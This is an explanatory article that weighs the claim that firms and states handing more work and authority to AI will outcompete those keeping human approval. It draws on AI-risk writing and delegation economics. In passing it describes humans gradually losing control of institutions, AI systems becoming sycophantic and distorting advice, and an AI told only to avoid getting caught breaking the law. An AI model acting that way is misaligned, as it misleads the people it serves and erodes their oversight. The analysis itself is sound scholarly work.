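# Does delegating more work to advanced AI give firms and states a competitive advantage?

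## The claim that heavier delegation wins, and what it must show

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. An insurer delegates when an AI system drafts its letters to customers, and it delegates more when the system also decides which claims to pay. Several writers on the risks of advanced AI argue that firms and states that hand over more work, and more power to act without approval, will outcompete those that hand over less, until no competitor can leave people in charge and still compete.

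The claim is important in the literature on AI risk because it explains how people could lose control of their own institutions without any machine seizing power. If it holds generally, a country that insists on human control when its rivals don't only weakens itself, so restraint requires an agreement among rivals. If it holds only in some industries or for some kinds of task, part of the pressure that boards and ministers feel comes from a mistaken belief that they will fall behind if they delegate less.

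### How the argument developed

An early version of the claim appears in *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Competition is a side issue in the post. Christiano's main worry is that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, than the things those measures stand for. He writes that when society notices something has gone wrong, some states may put on the brakes, but "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He gives no separate argument for this. He adds that appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals. This complicates any later test, because some of a heavy delegator's lead may exist only in the measurements.

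Two years later, Andrew Critch (2021) made competition central in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that automate less of their decision-making begin to fall behind, while those closest to full automation finish work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. In a variant, some countries loosen their rules to attract such companies, and these countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or lose significance.

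Critch argues that this process does not depend on who takes which step. Management may automate before or after engineering, and banks may resist or join in, but the pressure to produce faster pushes the same way each time. He also mentions, in passing, policy research on races to the top and the middle, and expects competition to work differently in different industries. This considerably qualifies a story in which the software spreads through nearly all of them.

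Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes in more detail how authority would pass from people to AI. Overseers start by checking the AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. A firm whose AI has produced good targeted advertisements from detailed instructions finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. The AI needs wider powers to pursue such open-ended goals, so it gets access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the right to hire and fire. Hendrycks argues that companies and countries that resist will lose out if the AIs are highly skilled at these tasks. His argument depends heavily on that condition, and he presents the whole scenario as hypothetical and far from certain.

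His account also includes an advantage that has little to do with skill. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same evolutionary reasoning and also describes strong pressures to cede control and reduce oversight.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the claim. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that competition to replace those people would remove the need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to national security policy. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", it describes commerce moving too fast for humans to understand, until replacing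 human managers seems inevitable "because to do otherwise courts immediate economic disadvantage".

### What the two 2025 texts argue from

In its central sentence, *Gradual Disempowerment* claims that companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control to AI, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. The sentence about oversight includes no figures or citation.

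Kulveit and colleagues describe three further incentives to delegate. First, a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. But a rival who can buy the same system can copy it just as cheaply. Second, AI labour is exempt from many of the rules that make human labour expensive, including minimum wages, social security contributions and income tax. This advantage comes from the law, so a legislature can remove it, and Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing revenue from AI. Third, firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills. The human alternative then gets worse even if the expectation was wrong, so the expectation alone could lead to more delegation.

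Kulveit and colleagues name geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and control as reasons for states to delegate more to AI. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind those that give AI more power, and the first to move may gain most. AI administrators could work around the clock, apply policy more consistently and eventually cost less than officials. They would also not take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction, as long as somebody manages to control them. The general idea is older than the present debate. Kulveit and colleagues quote the international relations scholars MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who write that under competitive conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory".

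All of this is reasoning from incentives. The economic figures in the paper describe how much today's economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and payments to labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Neither figure compares organisations that delegate much with organisations that delegate little. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking other measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. The paper doesn't show whether heavy delegators win, which is understandable because it is about a future that has not arrived.

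*Superintelligence Strategy* has a different weakness. It confuses the advantage of using AI with the advantage of delegating more to it. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with competitors who refuse to let AI "guide" decisions and end with AI making the decisions. They argue that a modern military force without AI would be outmatched, but this doesn't show that an army whose AI fires by itself would beat one whose AI only recommends targets. They advise states to integrate AI into command and control "carefully" and list meaningful human control there among the hard problems to solve, so they evidently do not think that the state which gives up the most control comes out best. They also expect a nation's economic power to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has, so a country that delegates heavily could prosper because of its chips rather than its delegation.

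### Breadth, authority and adoption

"Delegating more" to AI can mean increasing its breadth, its authority, or both. Breadth is the share of an organisation's tasks that AI performs. Authority is how far the AI may act without human approval, from advising, to acting after approval, to acting alone.

| What the AI may do | An insurer settling a claim | A welfare ministry deciding on a benefit |
|---|---|---|
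| Advise | It estimates the damage, and an employee decides what to pay | It suggests whether the applicant qualifies, and an official decides |
| Act after approval | It prepares the payment, which goes out once an employee confirms it | It drafts the award or refusal, and an official signs |
| Act alone | It pays or refuses, and nobody looks beforehand | It issues the decision, and an official sees the case only on appeal |

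Suppose one insurer uses AI in 80% of its tasks but has an employee approve everything. Another uses it in only 5% of its tasks, all of them small claims, but lets it pay them without approval. Neither clearly delegates more, because the first delegates with far more breadth and the second gives AI more authority. They also run different risks. The ministry could likewise let AI sort and summarise every file it receives while still making every decision itself.

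An organisation can also delegate more to AI than its organisation chart shows. It may require human review, meaning that a person checks an AI output or action before it takes effect, but give that person no time, information or freedom to refuse. In each of two stories in Critch's post, two countries install systems to detect an attack. In one story, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch its output under public instructions to retaliate whenever it reports an attack. The system malfunctions in both stories, and both end in the same catastrophic war.

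Adoption means any use of AI by an organisation, so it is a looser term than breadth or authority. Most surveys count adoption, and a rise in it doesn't show that competitors are giving up control. Every insurer in a country might use AI, and profit from it, with an employee approving each payment. Adoption would then be universal, but researchers couldn't compare firms that keep human approval with firms that drop it, because none would have dropped it.

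In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people working alone to face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from autonomous AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. If the teams outperform both unaided people and agents, then delegation gives an advantage, but the case for removing people fails.

A willingness to delegate also doesn't prove that delegating works. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average. The users were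 private individuals, often asking about relationships, so the findings apply to companies only by analogy. They do suggest one way people might hand over judgement for reasons other than results.

### What it means to be ahead

Delegation may let a firm produce at lower cost, respond faster, improve the quality of its work or operate at a larger scale. It gives the firm a competitive advantage only if the firm then does better than its rivals on whatever decides the contest. An insurer that settles claims in one day instead of ten has improved, but it gains no competitive advantage if its customers choose on price alone, or if every other insurer now settles in a day as well. The second case is an example of competitive parity, in which rivals have made the same gain and none is ahead because of it.

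Success can be measured by profit, market share or survival, and a firm can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it can gain market share by charging low prices but lose money. A firm that delegates almost nothing can also stay profitable because it has a licence, a patent or a good reputation. Market share and survival matter more than profit for the argument about human control, because its proponents predict that organisations under human direction will shrink, give in to competitive pressure or disappear.

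States have no single measure of success comparable to profit. A state may be ahead in military effectiveness, in administrative capacity (how reliably it collects taxes, pays benefits and enforces rules) or in economic growth. A ruler may also care most about staying in power, which can conflict with those goals. An autocrat who replaces unreliable officers with obedient machines gains an advantage over potential plotters at home, but the army may fight worse as a result. Kulveit and colleagues list the appeal of control alongside geopolitical competition, but a government that delegates to control its population need not be outcompeting any other government, and may keep delegating while its country falls behind.

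### Four things that have to be true

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into four steps.

1. Delegation improves performance, even after the organisation has paid for the AI's errors and for the people who check its work.
2. Rivals do not match the improvement.
3. The contest rewards the improvement with share, power or survival.
4. The gain continues when the organisation gives AI authority as well as tasks.

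If everybody copies the leader, the leader's advantage disappears, but an organisation that refuses to copy may still go under. Hendrycks expects corporations with less capable AI designs to copy better ones. The claim that organisations lose by holding back is therefore weaker than the claim that heavy delegators win, and the argument that humans will lose control mostly needs the weaker claim. It still needs the penalty for holding back to be large, and to fall on organisations that use AI widely but keep human approval, as well as on those that avoid AI altogether.

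A central question is whether humans keep the authority to approve what AI systems do. Proponents expect human approval to disappear mainly because of speed, along with the volume and complexity of the work. But removing approval also lets through mistakes that a reviewer would have caught, including rare losses large enough to outweigh many small gains. Keeping an AI system reviewable, correctable and faithful to its user's aims reduces its performance somewhat. If the reduction is small, a careful firm can accept it and stay in business for a very long time. The prediction that human control will become too great a disadvantage to keep requires the reduction to be large in the contests that matter, and to stay large as the tools for checking AI improve.

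Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. They also point out that delegation alone does not permanently remove human agency, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

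The available kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the claim. A controlled experiment can show whether using AI, or removing a human check, changes performance on a given task, but it usually includes no rivals. Company data can show whether firms that use more AI grow faster or earn more, but it is hard to tell whether AI is the cause, since well-run firms may adopt it earlier. Financial trading and automated pricing show what happens when machines already act alone against other machines, though feedback in these settings is unusually fast. War provides evidence of performance against an opponent who adapts, but weapons, money and troop numbers all change at the same time. Public administration records can show whether a ministry became faster or more accurate, but seldom whether its country gained on another. Court cases, fines and accident reports show how large the rare losses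 can be, but not how often heavy delegation goes well, because successes don't produce such records.

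## Theory of the single decision: when handing a task to AI pays

The argument that delegating to AI gives a competitive advantage starts from the claim that delegation improves an organisation's own results. Economists have long studied when it does, using a boss and a subordinate rather than a company and its AI. They call the person who delegates the principal and the person who does the task the agent. The agent usually knows more about the task but wants something slightly different, so a principal who delegates benefits from the agent's knowledge but loses some control.

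### Deciding and signing

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one. The boss can also study the options, and she can overrule him. If she has learned enough to compare the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves his proposal because choosing blindly would probably be worse, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

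The model also gives a value for her right to overrule him. Suppose she understands the options with probability E and he does with probability e. Her favourite project earns her B, and his earns her a fraction α of that. For given E and e, the right to overrule is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B to her. The right matters only when both are informed and they disagree. In an invented example, a manager understands half the decisions that reach her, an AI system understands 90% of them, and the two would choose the same option 95% of the time. Her right to overrule then changes about 2% of decisions.

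A boss might still give up this right, because a subordinate who can't be overruled works harder at finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole expect her to do so when a decision matters little to her, when she trusts the subordinate with it, or when it is too new for her to have relevant experience. They note that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions at headquarters, while divisions handled purchasing and manufacturing.

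A boss can also lose real authority while keeping her formal authority. If she has too many subordinates, she has little time to study each proposal. In a version of the model where checking delays a product's launch, she also checks less when the product will become obsolete sooner. An employee who must approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour is in a similar position. Removing that employee would save some money but change few decisions.

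### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

When an agent already has the relevant information, the principal can either ask for his advice or let him decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that she does better to let him decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. An agent who expects the principal to decide will distort his report to steer her. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that this distortion does far more damage than the bias in the decisions he would make himself. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Of the classic results on delegation, this result comes closest to supporting the claim that organisations lose by requiring human approval.

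Other economists dispute how far Dessein's main result extends. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* shows that a veto can beat delegation at any feasible level of conflict if the veto deters the agent from going ahead with poor projects and such projects are common enough. Dessein's result also assumes that the principal knows the agent's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that when she is unsure of it, either arrangement can be better.

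A laboratory experiment also tested limited delegation, with people playing managers and workers. A manager could let the worker choose among three projects but rule some of them out. Given the experiment's payoffs, a manager who delegates should allow a free choice when the chance of a conflict is below 30%, exclude the project the worker would pick in a conflict when the chance is between 30% and about 48%, and leave the worker no choice above that. Managers did impose tighter limits as conflict became more likely, but their choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no clear relationship to the chance of conflict. Companies can restrict AI in much the same way, with spending limits and lists of permitted actions, so an AI that acts alone need not have unlimited authority.

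### What changes when the agent is an AI

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up formal authority is weak when the agent is an AI. A junior manager may stop looking for good projects if his boss keeps overruling him, but an AI system has no such reason to reduce its effort. If its effort stays the same, the principal gains nothing in their model by surrendering the right to overrule, since she can keep the right and not use it. The case for letting AI act alone therefore has to rest on saving the time she spends checking and avoiding the delay this causes.

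Dessein's argument applies to AI only if the AI distorts its advice when a person will make the decision. It may well do so, since AI systems that learn from human approval can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. But the principal also needs to know how far the AI's aims differ from hers, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that assuming she knows this is unrealistic. A manager can learn an employee's biases over years of working together, but may have only months with an AI model before the vendor replaces it.

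An AI's account of its own work is weaker evidence of quality than an employee's would be. A long, careful analysis from a human adviser takes effort, which is some evidence that he took the question seriously. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that such signals lose much of their value when they come from an AI, because it can appear competent with almost no effort. The user needs sources and claims that somebody can check, and checking them takes time.

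The vendor is also a party to the arrangement. An employer can change an employee's incentives or instructions, but a company that rents a commercial model can't change the values its vendor trained into it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". Park gave several models 20 business dilemmas with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would change. One model was available in versions from before and after its vendor trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The scenarios were invented, and a company that trains its own model would avoid the problem. For other companies, better prompting may not be enough to make the AI follow their priorities.

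The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate prediction from judgment, by which they mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Suppose an AI estimates a 50% chance that an insurance claim for 1,000 is fraudulent. If refusing an honest customer would cost the insurer 5,000 in lawsuits and lost business, it should refuse only when the chance of fraud exceeds 83%, so it should pay this claim. If a wrongful refusal would cost only 500, the threshold falls to 33% and the insurer should refuse. An insurer that delegates only the prediction still makes this judgment itself. Park observes that language models blur the division, because they propose an action and give reasons for it. A manager who accepts the proposal has delegated the judgment too, perhaps without noticing.

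### What errors and checks cost

Whether review is worth paying for depends on how much an error costs, as an example with invented figures shows. A person costs 100 per task and makes an error in 2% of tasks. An AI system costs 5 and makes an error in 6%. Having a person review the AI's work costs another 20 and halves the error rate to 3%. If each error costs L, the expected cost per task is 100 + 0.02L for the person, 5 + 0.06L for the AI alone, and 25 + 0.03L for the reviewed AI.

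Review costs 20 per task and prevents three errors in every 100 tasks, so it pays for itself when the loss per error, L, exceeds about 667 (0.03L > 20). Below that, the AI alone is cheapest. Between 667 and 7,500, the reviewed AI is cheapest. Above 7,500, the person is cheapest, because they cost 75 more per task than the reviewed AI but make one fewer error per 100 tasks.

If a better AI makes errors in 1% of tasks and review still catches half of them, review prevents one error in every 200 tasks. The loss per error above which review pays for itself then rises to 4,000. The person working alone is now both more expensive and less accurate than the AI, so is never the cheapest option.

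| Loss per error | Person | AI alone, 6% errors | Reviewed AI, 3% errors left | AI alone, 1% errors | Reviewed AI, 0.5% errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 11 | 28 | 6 | 25.50 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 65 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 605 | 325 | 105 | 75 |

In general, review is worth its cost when that cost is less than the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that review catches and by the loss per error. Proponents of the claim that delegation gives an advantage are right that review becomes harder to justify for any given task as AI becomes more accurate. But better checking tools make review easier to justify by lowering its cost. If review catches half of all errors and its cost falls from 20 to 2, it is worthwhile when the loss per error is above 400, even if the AI makes errors in only 1% of tasks.

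Most of the saving in the example comes from breadth rather than authority. When an error costs 100, an organisation that replaces the person with the less accurate AI and keeps the review saves 74 per task. Dropping the review saves another 17. A firm that keeps human review is therefore much closer in cost to one that drops it than to one that avoids AI. The remaining gap still matters, because the task costs 28 with review and 11 without, and a firm that keeps review and sells nothing but this task would struggle to compete on price.

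The loss per error is easy to underestimate because it is an average. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost 100 each, and the last one costs a million. The average is then about 1,100, so review of the less accurate AI is worth paying for. But a firm that drops review will handle nearly 17,000 tasks, on average, before it makes the million-sized error. Until then, it will appear to save about 17 per task, and its managers will have good reason to think they decided correctly. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch expensive errors as often as cheap ones, and that they catch anything at all when they are tired or rushed. Experiments would have to test these assumptions.

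### Approval as the bottleneck

The calculation so far leaves out time. Amdahl's formula gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If a fraction p of the process becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1−p)+p/s) times faster.

If a 100-hour process consists of 90 hours of work that AI can do and 10 hours of human approval, an AI that does its part a hundred times faster cuts the 90 hours to 0.9 and the whole process to 10.9. The process is then about 9.2 times faster, and approval takes up 92% of the time. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. If AI also takes over the approval, at the same speed, the process takes one hour and is 100 times faster.

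Delay is the best argument for removing human approval, and it becomes stronger as AI improves. In the earlier example, review never cost more than 20 per task, but the delay it causes can grow to nearly all the time a process takes. If a contest goes to whoever acts first, an organisation that waits ten hours for a signature may lose to one that makes worse decisions without waiting.

But the argument holds only if the last tenth of the process is human approval. Often it is something else, such as drying concrete, a notice period required by law, or a customer who takes a week to return a form. If five of the ten hours are approval and the other five are a customer's delay, removing the approval makes the process about 17 times faster than it was originally, compared with 9.2 times if the approval stays. That is a gain, but far from a hundredfold. If the customer accounts for all ten hours,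 handing over authority saves no time.

Organisations can also shorten approval without abolishing it. Much of the approval time may be spent in a queue, which organisations can shorten by hiring more reviewers, so the delay becomes a problem of cost again. If people in the 100-hour process approve only one case in ten and AI handles the rest, the process becomes about 50 times faster on average. Aghion and Tirole describe another option, "contingent delegation", in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop him later at some cost. An insurer could let AI pay claims at once and recover mistaken payments afterwards. This keeps human control without making anyone wait, but it works only when somebody can notice the mistake and reverse it in time, which an army can't do once it has fired a shell.

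### When workers choose for themselves

In these models, the principal decides how much to delegate. In an office, employees often make that choice, and they may not bear the full consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker acts rationally, but an error harms the institution more than the worker.

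In Huang and colleagues' basic model, the worker delegates either everything or nothing, because if handing over a little is worthwhile, handing over more is better still. A tiny difference in skill can therefore determine whether a worker delegates all of the work or none. When the model includes a cost that rises with the amount delegated, delegation changes gradually with skill, but some workers still delegate more than is good for the institution.

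With their default figures, a better AI can leave an institution worse off. The worker succeeds in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose a worker can't spot AI errors at all and puts one unit of effort into each task. Delegating would save that unit but lose the worker 1.4 through extra failures, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI's success rate then rises to 70%, delegating loses the worker only 0.7, and the worker hands everything over. The institution saves 0.3 on effort but loses 1.3 from the extra failures. This harm arises when the AI is nearly as reliable as the worker, and it disappears by the time the two are equally reliable.

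Workers who are good at checking, by contrast, delegate, catch the errors, and become more valuable to the institution. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking well becomes more important than working fast. They illustrate how to estimate the model with data on one clinician, which is far too little to test the theory. The clinician diagnosed 17 of 38 cases fully correctly when working alone, and 15 when working with AI, which took a third less time.

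The model suggests that two firms with the same AI and the same rules could get opposite competitive results, depending on who checks the work and what they gain from checking it. A firm could also end up delegating heavily without deciding to, because its employees stop checking. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where the institution can observe it, makes them check more and reduces the harm. In practice, a firm would have to make sure it was paying for real scrutiny rather than a formality.

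### Where acting alone pays

Letting AI act without approval is most likely to be worthwhile when errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, when review costs more than the errors it would prevent, and when human approval is the main source of delay. Refunding small purchases often meets all these conditions. Approving a merger usually meets none of them, since an error could ruin the company, a review costs little compared with the sum at stake, and regulators may take months however quickly the buyer decides.

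The organisation must also be able to specify what it wants. An AI that follows the wrong instructions perfectly will make the same mistake in every case, with no reviewer left to notice it. People find it hard to put their preferences into words, even for simple choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence from Imas and colleagues (2025) that people differ substantially in how well they can state what they want, and that these differences affect economic results when an AI agent acts for them.

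Companies meet the same difficulty with human managers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager who buys raw materials. If the company tells him to buy at a fixed price, he can't save money when the market falls. If it tells him to buy at the lowest price, he may choose a supplier with poor materials. The company gives him discretion because it can't foresee everything that might matter. Fagan argues that discretion loses value once a company can compute the right decision, since a machine can then apply the rule continuously. But a task that a fixed rule can govern may need only ordinary software. Advanced AI adds more when no one can write the rule in advance, but in those cases the company will also find it hardest to say what it wants and to tell whether it got it.

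## Theory of rivalry: when a gain becomes an advantage over competitors

An organisation that gains from delegation may take customers or influence from its rivals, or the rivals may copy it before it can. Economists study this as selection, in which better performers gain market share while worse ones shrink, copy them or disappear.

### How better performers gain ground

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argues that firms survive by making profits, however they reach their decisions. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Alchian adds that a firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals. A company whose AI makes many poor decisions can therefore prosper if other companies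 make worse ones.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this idea into a formal theory in 1982. In their model, firms invest their retained earnings, so the most profitable ones grow fastest and eventually dominate (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). The model holds prices fixed and gives every firm access to the same technology.

Economists often describe selection with a replicator equation, borrowed from biology. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version, in which a firm's market share rises when its productivity is above the industry average and falls when it is below. Suppose heavy delegators hold a share x of the market and their sales grow at a rate g, while other firms' sales grow at a rate h. The delegators' share then changes at a rate of x(1 − x)(g − h) a year. The ratio of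 their share to the other firms' share, x/(1 − x), grows at the rate g − h, so after t years it is e^((g − h)t) times its initial value.

If firms that delegate more work to AI start with 10% of the market and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, they take about 44 years to reach half the market. This is ln 9 ÷ 0.05, because the ratio of their share to their rivals' share has to rise ninefold, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1. If rivals copy them after three years, both groups grow equally fast from then on and the shares stop changing.

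| Growth gap, points a year | Years from 10% to half the market | Delegators' share if rivals copy after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 11% |
| 10 | 22 | 13% |
| 20 | 11 | 17% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 33% |

A small lead must last for decades to transform an industry, while a very large one matters even if rivals soon copy it. A small lead is also hard to see. In the data that Dosi and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of firms' growth rates within an industry averaged around 20% in France and 40% in Britain. Managers would struggle to notice a 5-point gap amid that much variation, let alone trace it to delegation.

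### How long weaker firms survive

In the replicator equation, better performers grow faster, but among firms the link between productivity and growth is weak. Dosi and colleagues studied about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007, and found that productivity explained little of the difference in firms' growth. In an earlier study they cite, of French and Italian manufacturers, it explained only 3% to 5%. Industries became more productive mainly because individual firms improved, and less because productive firms took business from less productive ones. Such selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

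Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) give selection a larger role. They found that the movement of output towards more productive plants was very important to productivity growth in manufacturing. But plants opening and closing contributed very little over five-year periods.

Large differences in productivity can persist even among firms that make the same thing. The economist Chad Syverson compared American plants within narrowly defined industries, such as saw blade manufacturing, and found that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same materials, labour and machines as one at the 10th. He notes in the NBER Reporter (2012) that researchers have found even wider gaps in other sectors and countries. If a plant can survive while making about half as much as a competitor from the same inputs, a firm can probably survive the cost of some human review.

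These studies predate advanced AI, which could make selection stronger. A manufacturer that wants to double its output may have to build a factory and train staff, so even an excellent manufacturer grows slowly. A firm that sells work done by AI can expand by paying for more computing. But it still needs customers to switch to it, and in many industries they switch slowly.

Selection can also favour the lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a long run of success needn't be evidence of skill. Alchian expects uncertainty to make it more likely that profits go to the bold and lucky rather than the careful.

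Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner (1999) that firms which maximise expected profit don't maximise their chance of survival, because they pay their owners money that could have covered a run of losses.

A similar problem arises when a firm accepts a small risk of a very large loss. Suppose a careful firm grows by 10% every year. A rival without human review has a 5% chance each year of losing 90% of its value, and otherwise grows by 20%. The rival's average growth is 14.5% a year, but because growth compounds, its long-run rate is only about 6%. Even so, about 60% of such rivals would avoid the loss for their first ten years, and each would then be 2.4 times the size of a careful firm that started at the same size. Investors who compared the two at that point would probably back the rival, despite its lower long-run growth rate. Blume and Easley note that investors with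 mistaken expectations can keep an inefficient firm supplied with money, and the firm's fate then depends on how those investors fare.

### When every firm can buy the same AI

In *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991), the management scholar Jay Barney argued that a resource gives a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. Most companies rent their AI from vendors that offer the same model to anyone. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, many strategy researchers have concluded that widely available AI can't sustain an advantage by itself, because it is neither rare nor hard to imitate.

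Nicholas Carr made the same argument about computers in *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003). He compared information technology with railways and electricity, which gave early users an advantage but became ordinary costs of doing business once everybody had them. He advised companies to spend less, let others go first and pay more attention to the risks.

Firms and states can fall behind by not adopting a technology, even if adopting it would only keep them level with their rivals. Once all factories had electricity, it gave none of them a lead, but a factory without it would have been in serious trouble.

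How much a firm loses by not adopting AI depends partly on who keeps the savings. In the earlier cost example, when an error cost 100, a task cost 102 if a person did it and 28 if AI did it with human review. The first insurer to use the AI could keep the 74 difference as profit. Once other insurers use it too and compete on price, most of the 74 goes to their customers. An insurer that still relies on people then has costs 74 higher per task than its rivals, and it must change or leave the market. But if a single vendor controls the AI and charges an extra 70 per task, that insurer's costs are only 4 higher. Competition among AI vendors therefore increases the pressure to adopt AI by lowering its price.

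The usual reply to the parity argument is that firms can combine AI with things that rivals can't buy. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* gives data, routines and governance as examples. An insurer with decades of detailed claims records may get more from the same model than a new company would.

Reorganised work is probably even harder to copy. For *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants about their management practices. These practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as information technology did. About 40% of the variation in management was between plants belonging to the same firm. If companies struggle to copy good management between their own factories, an outside competitor will find it harder still. The figures are correlations from before the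 spread of generative AI, so they don't show how much an AI-based reorganisation would raise productivity.

Starting early may also help, since a firm learns by experience which tasks its AI gets wrong. It learns this largely from people who check the AI's work, so a firm that stops checking too soon may lose part of the benefit. But latecomers can buy a better model, hire people with experience and avoid early adopters' mistakes.

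Giving AI more authority is among the easiest moves to copy, because a rival that already has its systems in place can remove an approval step in an afternoon. If giving AI more authority produces a lasting lead, the lead probably comes from something that makes the added authority safe, such as better data or a reliable way of reversing mistakes.

### Delegating to influence a rival

Delegation can help a firm by changing what a rival does, as well as by improving the firm's own work. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) study owners who hire managers and give them goals other than profit. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales will produce more than a profit-seeking owner would. A competitor that knows this expects a lower price and cuts its own output.

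In a hypothetical market, two identical firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls steadily as output rises. Each earns 400 if both owners make the decisions themselves. If one owner appoints a suitably aggressive manager, that firm earns 450 and the other earns 225. If both appoint such managers, the price falls and each earns 288. Each owner earns more by delegating, whether or not the other does, but when both delegate they earn less than if neither had.

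An AI that sets production without human approval could play the manager's part. Human review would then be a disadvantage even if it were free and instant, because a competitor has less reason to back down if it expects a person to overrule the AI. A state may be tempted to automate retaliation for a similar reason, since an enemy may fear a machine that nobody can call off. But a false alarm could then start a war, as in Critch's story.

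The advantage depends on the rival knowing the AI's instructions and believing that the owner won't quietly change them. These conditions are often missing, because few firms publish such instructions and software is easy to alter. Fershtman and Judd also find that the result reverses when firms with differing products compete on price. Owners then prefer managers who care less about sales, which raises prices and both firms' profits. Algorithms that set prices could have a similar effect.

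### Races that leave nobody ahead

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a race in which firms replace workers with AI and then lose sales because the workers have less to spend. The firms are identical and choose at the same time what share of their jobs to automate. Each automated job saves money, but each additional job is harder to automate. A firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only part of the lost sales, since its former workers also bought from its competitors.

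This example of the race uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative parameter values and a wage of 100. AI does a job for 30, which saves the firm 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so the worker's income falls by 70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each automated job costs the industry 35 in sales. If the industry has seven firms, the one that automates the job loses only 5 of those sales and the others lose the remaining 30.

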